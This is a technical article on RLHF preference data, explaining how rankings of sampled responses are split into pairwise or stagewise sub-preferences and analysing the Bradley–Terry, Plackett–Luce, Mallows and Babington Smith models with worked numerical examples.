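# Splitting a ranking of sampled responses into smaller preferences for training

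## Sampled responses, rankings and the two probability models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of several answers is better. Engineers use it when people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a rule for one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data and use it to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers from the reward model.

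Preference data often arrives as a ranking of several responses to one prompt, from best to worst. Most training methods break the ranking into smaller statements, such as "the first response beats the third", and add up a loss for each of them. (A loss is the quantity that training reduces.) Each statement is a sub-preference, and the rule that turns one ranking into a list of sub-preferences is a split. Some papers use "sub-preference" differently, for judgments on separate qualities. *Beyond Single* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it for judgments on logical consistency and factual accuracy.

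### How a ranking comes about

A language model writes its response piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give different responses on different runs. In this section, x is the prompt and y₁ to y_K are the K responses that someone will rank. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the standard set-up, in which a prompt is drawn from a fixed collection, existing models generate K responses to it, and a human labeler ranks all K in order of preference.

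The judge can be a person, an AI model or a fixed scoring program. Human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and Lambert notes that many teams new to the method use judgments from AI models instead. They give a language model the prompt, the responses and instructions on how to judge, much as they would a human labeler. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), the ranked items are short segments of a simulated robot's behaviour rather than text, and a vision-language model supplies the preferences. For one experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) sampled 4 continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings and used an existing sentiment classifier to choose the better continuation in each pair. This gave 6 pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all.

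Comparison is attractive because people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert points out. Some datasets also contain a separate rating for each response, say from 1 to 5, but common practice is to train on the order alone. The order shows only that the top response is better than the others in the set, so the ranking can look the same whether all K responses are right or all are wrong.

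Ranking more than two responses at a time gives more comparisons for each text a labeler reads. A labeler who ranks K responses reads K texts, and the ranking contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, one for every pair. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which Lambert uses as his example, had 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. To get 36 comparisons from separate pairs of new responses, a labeler would have to read 72 texts instead of 9.

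Ranking does save work, but the 36 comparisons it produces carry less information than 36 independent answers would. Three yes-or-no questions about A, B and C (is A better than B, B than C, A than C?) can be answered in eight ways, and only six of these are rankings. The other two are cycles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the answer to one question partly determines the answer to another.

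### Why a loss needs a probability

Training needs a numerical score r(x, y) for each response, higher for more preferred responses. Requiring only that the scores follow the judge's order fails when judgments conflict, because no set of scores satisfies both "A over B" and "B over A". Two labelers may rank the same responses differently, and Lambert mentions that a person's preferences can shift while labeling many examples in a row. The requirement also leaves the size of the gaps between scores open, since scores of 3, 2, 1 and scores of 300, 2, 1 give the same order.

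A probability model deals with both difficulties by assigning a probability to each possible judgment, given the scores. Training then searches for the scores that make the judgments in the dataset most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. In practice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which turns products of probabilities into sums. Conflicting judgments become informative because how often they occur indicates how far apart the scores should be.

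### The Bradley–Terry model for two responses

For a single comparison nearly everyone uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a positive number w, its worth, equal to the exponential of its score. The probability that the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then the worth of y₁ as a share of the two worths together:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

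Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability. If two responses have worths of 2 and 1, the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the first, so it wins two comparisons in three.

The loss for one observed comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Gradient descent on this loss raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by an amount proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the current scores gave to the observed result, so unexpected results change the scores more. Suppose that A's true probability of beating B is 2/3 and that the current scores already imply this. Two thirds of the comparisons then raise A's score by an amount proportional to 1/3, and one third lower it by an amount proportional to 2/3. These changes cancel on average, so training settles at the true gap between the scores.

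### The Plackett–Luce model for a whole ranking

For more than two responses the standard choice is the Plackett–Luce model, after Robin Plackett and R. Duncan Luce. The judge picks the best of all K responses, each with probability proportional to its worth, sets the winner aside, picks the best of those that remain by the same rule, and continues until one is left. With the responses numbered in the order of the ranking, the probability is

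$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}} = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + \dots + w_K} \cdot \frac{w_2}{w_2 + \dots + w_K} \cdots \frac{w_K}{w_K}$$

Drawing balls at random from an urn gives the same probabilities. The urn holds balls of K colours, in numbers proportional to the worths. The colour of the first ball drawn takes first place. All balls of that colour are then removed, another draw decides second place, and so on.

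The last factor is always 1 because only one response remains. For K = 2, the formula gives w₁/(w₁ + w₂) × w₂/w₂ = w₁/(w₁ + w₂). This is the Bradley–Terry probability, so the pairwise model is the two-response case of the ranking model.

In both models, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, because this multiplies each numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for the full Plackett–Luce model, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. Rankings of this kind can therefore determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If a response to one question scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, the rankings alone give no reason to think the first is better.

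### Three responses with worths 4, 2 and 1

The later arguments are easier to check with a small example, in which a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true worths of 4, 2 and 1. Their scores are the natural logarithms of these worths, about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The responses have six possible rankings, written with the best response first.

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability | Decimal |
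|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4/7 | 2/3 | 40/105 | 0.381 |
| ACB | 4/7 | 1/3 | 20/105 | 0.190 |
| BAC | 2/7 | 4/5 | 24/105 | 0.229 |
| BCA | 2/7 | 1/5 | 6/105 | 0.057 |
| CAB | 1/7 | 4/6 | 10/105 | 0.095 |
| CBA | 1/7 | 2/6 | 5/105 | 0.048 |

If 105 labelers ranked these responses and the model described them well, about 40 would return the true order and the other 65 would get at least one pair the wrong way round. Since most rankings at these worths would disagree with the true scores, a disagreement doesn't show that the labeler was careless.

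How much a swap of neighbours changes a ranking's probability depends on where in the ranking it happens. The rows ACB and BAC each differ from ABC by one such swap, and in both cases the swapped responses have worths in the ratio 2 to 1. Yet ACB has probability 20/105 and BAC has 24/105. Swapping B and C at the bottom changes only the second factor, from 2/3 to 1/3. Swapping A and B at the top halves the first factor but raises the second from 2/3 to 4/5, because the strong response A is still available for second place and is more likely than B to beat C.

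The table also matches Bradley–Terry on every pair. A is above B in the rows ABC, ACB and CAB, which add up to 70/105, or 2/3, the Bradley–Terry probability 4/(4 + 2). The rows with B above C also add up to 2/3, and those with A above C add up to 84/105, or 4/5. Someone who saw only one pair from each ranking therefore could not tell whether the judge had ranked three responses or compared two.

### Two uses for the scores

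The score r(x, y) in these formulas can come from a separate reward model or from the language model being trained. In the older approach, developers train a reward model, which they usually build from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number, as Lambert describes. They fit it to the preferences and then use it to pick the best of several responses or to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The other approach trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, the score is an implicit reward based on how much more or less probable a response is under the trained model than under a fixed reference model.

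People have used both pairs and whole rankings to train reward models and to train language models directly, so the choice of how to split a ranking is separate from the choice between those two approaches. InstructGPT fitted its reward model to all the pairs in each ranking, while the early Starling models, by Lambert's account, used a loss based on Plackett–Luce. For direct training, Rafailov and colleagues used pairs in their film-review experiment but also derived a version of their loss for complete rankings. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies that version to ranked descriptions of videos, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts it to rankings that may be unreliable.

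### When a product can stand in for the ranking

Suppose the judge returns ABC. The Plackett–Luce probability is 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381, the product of the probabilities of two sub-preferences: A is the best of three, and B is the better of the remaining two. This product is exact because each choice is made from the responses left after the earlier one. Multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the three pairs as if they were independent gives 2/3 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 0.356, which is not the probability of the ranking even though each factor is correct for its own pair.

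*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) cites a known property of the Plackett–Luce model, that comparisons within one ranking are independent if no response appears in more than one of them. Given four responses, "A over B" and "C over D" are independent, so the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. "A over B" and "A over C" share a response. In the running example, their separate probabilities multiply to 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15, or 0.533, but the probability that A beats both is 4/7, or 0.571, because A is a little more likely to have beaten C if it has beaten B.

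Under the model, comparisons of separate pairs are independent, but a human judge's comparisons may not be. The same paper shows that a single ranking of many responses could supply many independent comparisons of the same two items if one entered several copies of each, but it adds that one evaluator seems unlikely to rank all those copies independently. Whether one may replace the probability of a ranking with a product over its parts therefore depends on how the ranking is split, how the judge produces rankings, and what the product is for. The purpose matters because a product that gives the wrong probability for a ranking might still lead training to the right scores.

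## The ways to split one ranking

A judge ranks four responses to one prompt as A over B over C over D. This ranking can yield from one to six sub-preferences, depending on how it is split. Statisticians call splitting a ranking into pairs rank-breaking. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) defines it as extracting pairwise comparisons from a ranking and then fitting scores with a method for paired comparisons, as though the comparisons were independent.

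Four responses have 24 possible orders. A simple way to measure how much of the ranking a split keeps is to count the orders that agree with all of its sub-preferences. If only the original order does, the sub-preferences are enough to rebuild the ranking.

### Splits that keep the full order

The stagewise split follows the Plackett–Luce picture of a judge who repeatedly picks the best remaining response. It gives three choices:

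- A is the best of A, B, C and D.
- B is the best of B, C and D.
- C is the better of C and D.

Each response remains an option until it wins, so A appears in one of these choices, B in two, and C and D in all three. A ranking of K responses gives K−1 choices. Listing the winners in order and then D, which never wins, recovers the ranking.

A judge may also stop early and rank only the best m items of a set. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) studies this kind of feedback, which the first m stages produce. With m = 2, the judge picks A and then B but leaves C and D unordered. With m = 1, the judge only picks A from the four.

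The all-pairs split pairs each response with every response ranked below it. For a ranking of A, B, C and D, from best to worst, it gives A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Each response appears three times. Counting wins recovers the ranking, since A has three, B two, C one and D none. Half of the pairs are redundant for recording the order, because they follow from the others, as A over C follows from A over B and B over C. *Data-driven Rank Breaking* describes this split, with every pair weighted equally, as naive but widely used.

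Weighting every pair equally gives long rankings a large influence, because a ranking of nine responses adds six times as many terms to the loss as a ranking of four. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) instead give each pair from a ranking of K items a weight of 1/(K−1). The pairs from four responses then have a total weight of 2 and the pairs from nine have 4.5, so the total weight grows in proportion to the number of responses.

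The adjacent split keeps only A over B, B over C and C over D. The responses at the two ends appear once and those in the middle twice. The full ranking can be rebuilt from these three comparisons, so they record the order as completely as all six pairs do. However, the adjacent split has no separate loss term for A over C, A over D or B over D. It also grows much more slowly with the length of the ranking. For 1,000 items, it has 999 comparisons, while the all-pairs split has 499,500.

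Sub-preferences can also be smaller rankings. With four responses ranked A to D, taking every set of three gives A over B over C, A over B over D, A over C over D, and B over C over D. Each response appears in three of these triples and each pair in two. For example, A over B appears in the first two triples. The triples keep the full order, and one can split each again, for example into two stagewise choices. The number of triples rises faster than the number of pairs, from 4 triples for four responses to 84 for nine.

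### Splits that keep part of the order

Pairing the first response with each of the others gives A over B, A over C and A over D. A appears three times and the others once each. These pairs leave out the order of B, C and D, so six of the 24 possible orderings are consistent with them.

This split pairs the winner with each of the other responses, so it also works when the judge has picked a favorite without ranking the rest. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) gives an example in which a is chosen from a, b and c, and the choice becomes a over b and a over c. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) calls this method ALL and compares it with ONE, which takes only one pair from each choice. When A is chosen as the best of four responses, the three resulting pairs contain the same information as that choice but lead to a different loss.

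The best-versus-worst split goes further and keeps only A over D. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 agree with that preference. Someone who knew how the pair was selected could narrow these to two, since A must have come first and D last. But the loss for the pair is the same as if A and D had been the only responses.

Disjoint pairs use every response once, with no response in two pairs. Four responses allow three matchings:

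- A over B, and C over D
- A over C, and B over D
- A over D, and B over C

One can match four responses by rank, for instance by always pairing neighbours, so that the first is paired with the second and the third with the fourth. One can also match them at random, so that each of the three possible matchings has probability 1/3. Hajek and colleagues use random matching and call it independence-preserving breaking. Any of the three matchings leaves six possible orders of the four responses. With an odd number of responses, one is left over.

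*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) describes another way of matching, for data in which many people rank the same items. For four items, it takes four rankings at a time, reads two disjoint pairs from each, and keeps exactly one comparison for each of the six possible pairs. The assignment of pairs doesn't depend on how anyone ranked the items. The method needs several rankings to cover all the pairs, so it can't work on a dataset with only one ranking per set of sampled responses.

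The disjoint pieces can be larger than pairs. In a simulation, Hajek and colleagues generated Plackett–Luce rankings of 1,024 items and cut each one at random into smaller rankings that shared no items. They varied the size of the pieces from 512 items down to 2 and fitted scores to them. The pairs were valid comparisons but contained much less information than the whole rankings. With many rankings, using pairs instead of whole rankings multiplied the squared error of the scores by roughly 4 when all the true scores were equal, and by roughly 6 when they were spread between −2 and 2.

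### The breaking graph

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, introduced a compact way to describe pairwise splits. Draw a node for each position in the ranking, from 1 for the top to K for the bottom. An edge between two nodes means that the split compares the responses in those two positions. The edges need no arrows, because the response in the higher position always wins. For four responses, the pairwise splits look like this:

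| Split | Edges | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 | Every node joined to every other |
| Adjacent | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | Chain |
| First against each other | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 | Star centred on 1 |
| Best versus worst | 1–4 | Single edge |
| Disjoint pairs of neighbours | 1–2, 3–4 | Two separate edges |

The nodes are positions, not responses. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, stress that two items left uncompared in one ranking may still be compared in another, where they hold different positions. Under the best-versus-worst split, the ranking A over B over C over D gives no comparison between B and C. If a second labeler returns B over A over D over C, the same split yields B over C. If each prompt has only one ranking, however, a missing edge means that the split never compares the two responses directly.

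Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, give each edge a weight, which sets how many comparisons to take from that pair of positions, with fractions allowed. One of their examples, for three items, uses weights of 1/3 on edges 1–2 and 1–3 and 1/2 on edge 2–3. If one judge ranks A over B over C and another ranks them in reverse, A's win over B comes from positions 1 and 2 and counts 1/3, while B's win over A comes from positions 2 and 3 and counts 1/2. Likewise, C's win over B counts 1/3 and B's win over C counts 1/2. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these weighted comparisons gives B a worth of 1.5 and A and C worths of 1, whereas equal weights would give all three the same worth.

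With random matching, the edges change from one ranking to the next. Over many rankings of four responses, each of the six possible edges appears a third of the time, so the average is the all-pairs graph with a weight of 1/3 on every edge. This is the same weight, 1/(K−1), that Hajek and colleagues give to all pairs.

The position-k breaking is the set of edges from position k to every later position. For four responses there are three of these:

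- Position-1: edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4
- Position-2: edges 2–3 and 2–4
- Position-3: edge 3–4

The position-1 breaking is the first-against-each-other split. Every edge of the all-pairs graph belongs to exactly one position-k breaking, so the three breakings together make up the all-pairs split. Each breaking also corresponds to a stage of the stagewise split, so the all-pairs split is the stagewise split with each choice broken into pairs. For example, at stage 2 the judge picks B from B, C and D, and this choice becomes B over C and B over D, the position-2 breaking.

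Combining only the position-1 and position-2 breakings gives the five comparisons available from a judge who ranks just the top two. The chain of adjacent pairs is not a combination of position-k breakings, because it includes 1–2 without 1–3 or 1–4. The position-1 breaking, which supplies 1–2, includes all three. Best versus worst and disjoint pairs of neighbours are not such combinations either, for the same reason. Whether a split is such a combination affects whether it recovers the right scores.

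A breaking graph cannot represent the stagewise split, because each edge joins only two responses and a stage can involve a choice from three or four. *Generalized Rank-Breaking* extends these graphs with "hyper edges", each of which places one set of items above another. Hyper edges also work when judges sort responses into groups.

### The splits compared

The split affects the scores from the first training step. Suppose that each of the four responses has its own adjustable score and that all four start equal. Every pair then has a probability of 1/2, so each comparison raises the winner's score by half the step size and lowers the loser's by the same amount. In units of the step size, the all-pairs split changes the scores of A, B, C and D by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The adjacent split changes them by +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, because B and C each win one comparison and lose one. This is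 the same first step as under best versus worst. B starts to rise above C only at the second step, once A and D have moved away from them.

Training on disjoint pairs of neighbours raises the scores of A and C by half a unit and lowers those of B and D by the same amount. C now has a higher score than B, although the judge preferred B. No sub-preference from this ranking compares the two, so any correction has to come from other data.

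How much of the order a split preserves also depends on K. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders. Comparing the top-ranked response with each of the others takes eight comparisons and leaves 40,320 of these orders. Four disjoint pairs take half as many comparisons and leave only 22,680, because the pairs share no responses and each one halves the number of orders. With four responses, comparing the top-ranked one with the others leaves six orders, and so do two disjoint pairs.

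| Split | Sub-preferences from four responses | Sub-preferences from K responses | Appearances of A, B, C, D | Overlap between sub-preferences | Orders of four that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagewise | 3 choices | K−1 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | Each set of options contains the next | 1 |
| All pairs | 6 pairs | K(K−1)/2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Each pair shares a response with four of the other five | 1 |
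| Adjacent | 3 pairs | K−1 | 1, 2, 2, 1 | Neighbouring pairs share one response | 1 |
| All triples | 4 rankings of three | K(K−1)(K−2)/6 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Any two triples share two responses | 1 |
| First against each other | 3 pairs | K−1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | All pairs share A | 6 |
| Disjoint pairs | 2 pairs | K/2, rounded down | 1, 1, 1, 1 | None | 6 |
| Best versus worst | 1 pair | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | None | 12 |

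## When the probability of a ranking factors into its parts

Anyone can write the probability of a ranking as a product, whatever the judge is like. For the ranking ABC, with the best response first,

$$P(ABC) = P(A \text{ first}) \times P(B \text{ second} \mid A \text{ first})$$

where the bar means "given that". C takes the last place automatically, so it adds no factor. This is the chain rule of probability, and it needs no assumption about how the judge chooses. For the same reason, it can't predict anything by itself. With three responses, the first choice takes two free numbers, and the second choice takes one more for each possible winner. Those five numbers are enough to give the six rankings any probabilities that sum to 1. Four responses need 23 free numbers and nine need 362,879.

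### From the chain rule to Plackett–Luce

Suppose a judge has picked A and B from four responses and must now choose between C and D. The chain rule lets this choice depend on whether A or B came first. The judge might, for example, lean towards the answer that resembles the one just picked. Assume instead that only the remaining set matters, and write P(y | S) for the probability that the judge picks y from the set S. Then

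$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = P(y_1 \mid \{y_1,\dots,y_K\}) \times P(y_2 \mid \{y_2,\dots,y_K\}) \times \cdots \times P(y_{K-1} \mid \{y_{K-1}, y_K\})$$

*Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) calls this process repeated selection. Statisticians call a distribution over rankings L-decomposable if it factors in this way. The L stands for "left", the end where a written ranking starts. The choices are independent only given the sets they are made from, and those sets depend on the earlier choices because a response that has already won can't win again.

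With three responses, repeated selection allows any probability distribution over the rankings, because the two responses that remain identify the one that was removed. With four responses, it reduces the number of free parameters from 23 to 17, and with nine, from 362,879 to 1,793.

Choices from different sets can still be unrelated. A judge could choose B twice as often as C when A is available, but choose C more often than B when it is not. Luce's choice axiom rules this out by requiring the odds between two responses to stay the same whatever other responses are available, a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

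If the odds never change, one number per response describes them all. Give C a worth of 1, and give every other response a worth equal to its odds against C. The odds between any two responses are then the ratio of their worths. Since the probabilities within a set must sum to 1,

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{w_y}{\sum_{z \in S} w_z}$$

Using this formula at every stage gives the Plackett–Luce model. The derivation assumes that every response has some chance of winning. In the running example, where A, B and C have worths 4, 2 and 1, the judge picks B first with probability 2/7 and C first with probability 1/7. The 2 to 1 odds of B over C must also hold after A has won, so B then takes second place with probability 2/3. The model has only K−1 free numbers for K responses, which is two for three responses and eight for nine.

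Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, list repeated selection and Luce's axiom as separate conditions, and a model can meet one without the other. The Mallows model, for example, meets only the first. It starts from a reference order and divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number for every pair that the ranking reverses. Seshadri and colleagues explain that repeated selection produces this model if a response's weight is divided by that number for each remaining response that ranks above it in the reference order.

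If the reference order is ABC and the fixed number is 2, the three responses have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4 when all are available, so they are chosen first with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, as in the running example. If B is chosen first, only A remains above C, so the odds of choosing A over C are 2 to 1, down from 4 to 1 when B was available. BAC therefore has probability 20/105, compared with 24/105 under Plackett–Luce, and BCA has probability 10/105, compared with 6/105. The other four rankings have the same probabilities in both models.

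The stagewise split is exact for any judge who ranks by repeated selection, but the usual stagewise loss also requires Luce's axiom because it calculates each choice's probability from worths. Seshadri and colleagues keep the stages but let a response's weight depend on which others remain. Their model predicts unseen election ballots, sushi preferences and race results better than Plackett–Luce.

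### The same formula from noisy utilities

In a random utility model, the judge instead forms a noisy impression of each response, called its utility, and sorts the responses by utility. The utility of response i is U_i = r_i + ε_i, where r_i is its score and ε_i is random noise. Plackett–Luce follows if the noise terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that Gumbel noise is at most z is exp(−e^(−z)), so the probability that U_i is at most u is exp(−w_i e^(−u)).

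Nguyen, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization*, derive the probability of a first choice from this. Suppose A's utility equals u. The probabilities that B and C lie below u multiply, because the noise terms are independent. Weighting by the density of A's utility, which is 4e^(−u) exp(−4e^(−u)), and integrating over u gives

$$P(A \text{ first}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 4e^{-u}\, e^{-4e^{-u}}\, e^{-2e^{-u}}\, e^{-e^{-u}}\, du = \int_0^{\infty} 4e^{-7t}\, dt = \frac{4}{7}$$

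with the substitution t = e^(−u).

Second place works in a similar way. If A wins with utility u, B and C both lie below u, which has probability exp(−3e^(−u)). The probability that both lie below u and B is above C is

$$\int_{e^{-u}}^{\infty} 2e^{-3t}\, dt = \frac{2}{3}\, e^{-3e^{-u}}$$

Dividing the second probability by the first gives 2/3 for every value of u. Learning that A won, or even how high its utility was, provides no information about the order of B and C. The probability of ABC is therefore 4/7 × 2/3, as before.

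Other kinds of noise generally lack this property. Suppose A always has utility 5, C always has 3, and B has either 10 or 1 with equal probability. B beats C half the time. But if A comes first, B's utility must be 1, so C always comes second. If the judge instead drew new utilities before each choice, B would still beat C half the time after A was chosen. Sorting one set of utilities and drawing new ones for each choice therefore generally give different ranking probabilities, although they give the same ones under Gumbel noise.

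The Gumbel case can also be pictured as a race in which each response finishes at time e^(−U), so the highest utility finishes first. At every moment, an unfinished response's chance of finishing in the next instant is proportional to its worth. Statisticians call this rate a hazard. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that the Plackett–Luce formula is the same as one from the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying lifetimes. Hazards in that model may rise or fall over time, as long as the ratio between any two stays constant. The exact Gumbel shape is therefore not essential, because stretching or compressing the time scale doesn't change the order of finish.

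Constant ratios are still a strong requirement, and a response that divides its judges can violate it. Suppose C comes first in half of all rankings and last in the other half, while A and B are equally good. The first choices imply worths of 2 for C and 1 each for A and B. Plackett–Luce then predicts that C comes last in one ranking out of six, but the true share is one half. Nagpal expects errors of this kind on polarising topics but doesn't measure their size.

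### Ranking from the bottom up

A judge may also rank from the bottom up, discarding the worst response first, then the worst of the rest. Seshadri and colleagues call this repeated elimination. The chain rule still applies. In the running example, C comes last with probability 64/105, B with 30/105 and A with 11/105. When C is last, A ranks above B with probability 40/64, so the product is 64/105 × 40/64 = 40/105, the correct probability of ABC.

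Luce's axiom does not hold for these eliminations, because the odds between two responses change when a third could also come last. When only B and C remain, the odds that C comes last rather than B are 2 to 1. When A could also come last, they are 64 to 30, or about 2.1 to 1. The odds that C comes last rather than A are 4 to 1 when only those two remain, and 64 to 11, or about 5.8 to 1, when B could also come last. So if a judge follows Plackett–Luce when picking responses from best to worst, the same rankings do not fit the model when read from worst to best.

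A judge who obeys the axiom while eliminating discards each response with probability proportional to 1 divided by its worth. With the same worths, C is discarded first with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and A with 1/7. ACB then has probability 24/105 and BAC has 20/105, whereas under top-down choice ACB has 20/105 and BAC has 24/105. BCA and CAB also swap probabilities. ABC and CBA keep theirs, but only because each worth is double the next.

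The two judges nonetheless have the same Bradley–Terry probability for every pair. Pairwise data therefore can't show whether a judge chooses the best response first or eliminates the worst first, so anyone using a stagewise loss has to determine this from complete rankings or the judge's instructions. For a judge who eliminates, one can reverse each ranking, fit Plackett–Luce, and negate the resulting scores.

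### Why overlapping pairs do not factor

When two pairs share a response, the result of one affects the probability of the other. The probability of A over B is 2/3. Given that result, the probability of B over C falls from 2/3 to 4/7, because a loss to A suggests that the judge's impression of B was poor. Given both results, A over C is certain. By the chain rule, the true probability of ABC is 2/3 × 4/7 × 1 = 8/21 (0.381). Treating the pairs as independent replaces 4/7 with 2/3 and 1 with 4/5, which gives 16/45 (0.356).

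These errors do not cancel out over the six rankings. The all-pairs products for ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA are 16/45, 8/45, 8/45, 2/45, 2/45 and 1/45. They sum to 37/45. The missing 8/45 is the probability of a cycle, which no ranking can contain:

- A over B, B over C and C over A has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45.
- B over A, C over B and A over C has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/45.

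The missing share becomes much larger as K grows. For nine equally good responses, 36 independent comparisons have about 69 billion equally likely outcomes, and only 362,880 of them are rankings, so the products sum to about 0.000005.

Dividing every product by 37/45 makes them sum to 1 and gives ABC a probability of 16/37 (0.432). Babington Smith proposed models of this form in the 1950s, in which a judge compares every pair independently and starts over whenever the results form a cycle. Starting over changes the pair probabilities, so A beats B with probability 26/37 (0.703) instead of 2/3.

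Babington Smith models are L-decomposable, but they generally violate Luce's axiom. In the example, the odds of A against B are 24 to 10 for first place, but 2 to 1 for second place if the judge picks C first. The Mallows model is a special case in which every pair has the same probability of agreeing with the reference order, which was 2/3 in the earlier example. In general, the divisor is a sum over all K! rankings, and Seshadri and colleagues describe Babington Smith's model as intractable.

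The usual all-pairs loss leaves out this divisor, so it is not the exact likelihood of a Babington Smith model either. Han and Xu treat it as the likelihood of a misspecified model that gives each pair the right probability but ignores the dependence between pairs. Training on this loss can still be reasonable.

### A proof for any pair probabilities

The problem extends beyond Bradley–Terry. Nguyen and colleagues prove that simple products of pair probabilities can break the addition rule, under which the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen. They dispute a 2017 claim by González and colleagues that one can trivially map rankings to pairwise preferences.

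Suppose that the probability of every ranking is the product of all its pairs. A is above B in the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB, so

$$\begin{aligned}
P(A \succ B) &= P(ABC) + P(ACB) + P(CAB) \\
&= P(A \succ B)\,\big[P(A \succ C) + P(C \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\big] \\
&= P(A \succ B)\,\big[1 - P(C \succ A)\,P(B \succ C)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the fact that B over C and C over B have probabilities that sum to 1. The two ends of the calculation agree only if

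$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = 0$$

The left side is the probability of a cycle among independent comparisons. It is zero only if at least one of the three preferences in the cycle has probability zero. In the running example, the three products with A above B sum to 26/45 instead of 30/45, and the difference of 4/45 is the probability of this cycle.

One might think that the adjacent split avoids the trouble, because A over C follows from A over B and B over C. Suppose, then, that P(ABC) = P(A ≻ B) P(B ≻ C), and likewise for the other rankings. Write a for the probability of A over B, b for B over C and c for C over A. The addition rule now requires

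$$a = ab + (1-c)(1-b) + ca, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (a+b-1)(1-c) = ab$$

Nguyen and colleagues give a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 as a counterexample, since c would then have to be above 1. In fact, no probabilities a, b and c strictly between 0 and 1 satisfy the equation. Because (1−a)(1−b) is positive, a + b − 1 is smaller than ab, and multiplying it by 1 − c, which is between 0 and 1, can't raise it to ab.

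The adjacent products in the running example sum to 61/45, which is more than 1 because each cycle contains three chains and is therefore counted three times. For instance, the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A contains the chains for ABC, BCA and CAB.

| Ranking | Top-down Plackett–Luce | Bottom-up elimination | All-pairs product | Babington Smith | Adjacent product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
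| ABC | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.356 | 0.432 | 0.444 |
| ACB | 0.190 | 0.229 | 0.178 | 0.216 | 0.267 |
| BAC | 0.229 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.216 | 0.267 |
| BCA | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.133 |
| CAB | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.133 |
| CBA | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.111 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.822 | 1 | 1.356 |

### Disjoint sets of responses

Disjoint pairs from a Plackett–Luce ranking are independent because the judge's utilities are independent. The order of A and B depends only on their utilities, and the order of C and D depends only on theirs. The same argument works for disjoint groups of any size and any noise distribution, as long as the utilities are independent. Under Plackett–Luce, the ranking within each group also has the same probability as if the judge had seen only that group. Han and Xu call this internal consistency, and it holds because leaving out a response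 doesn't change the utilities of the others.

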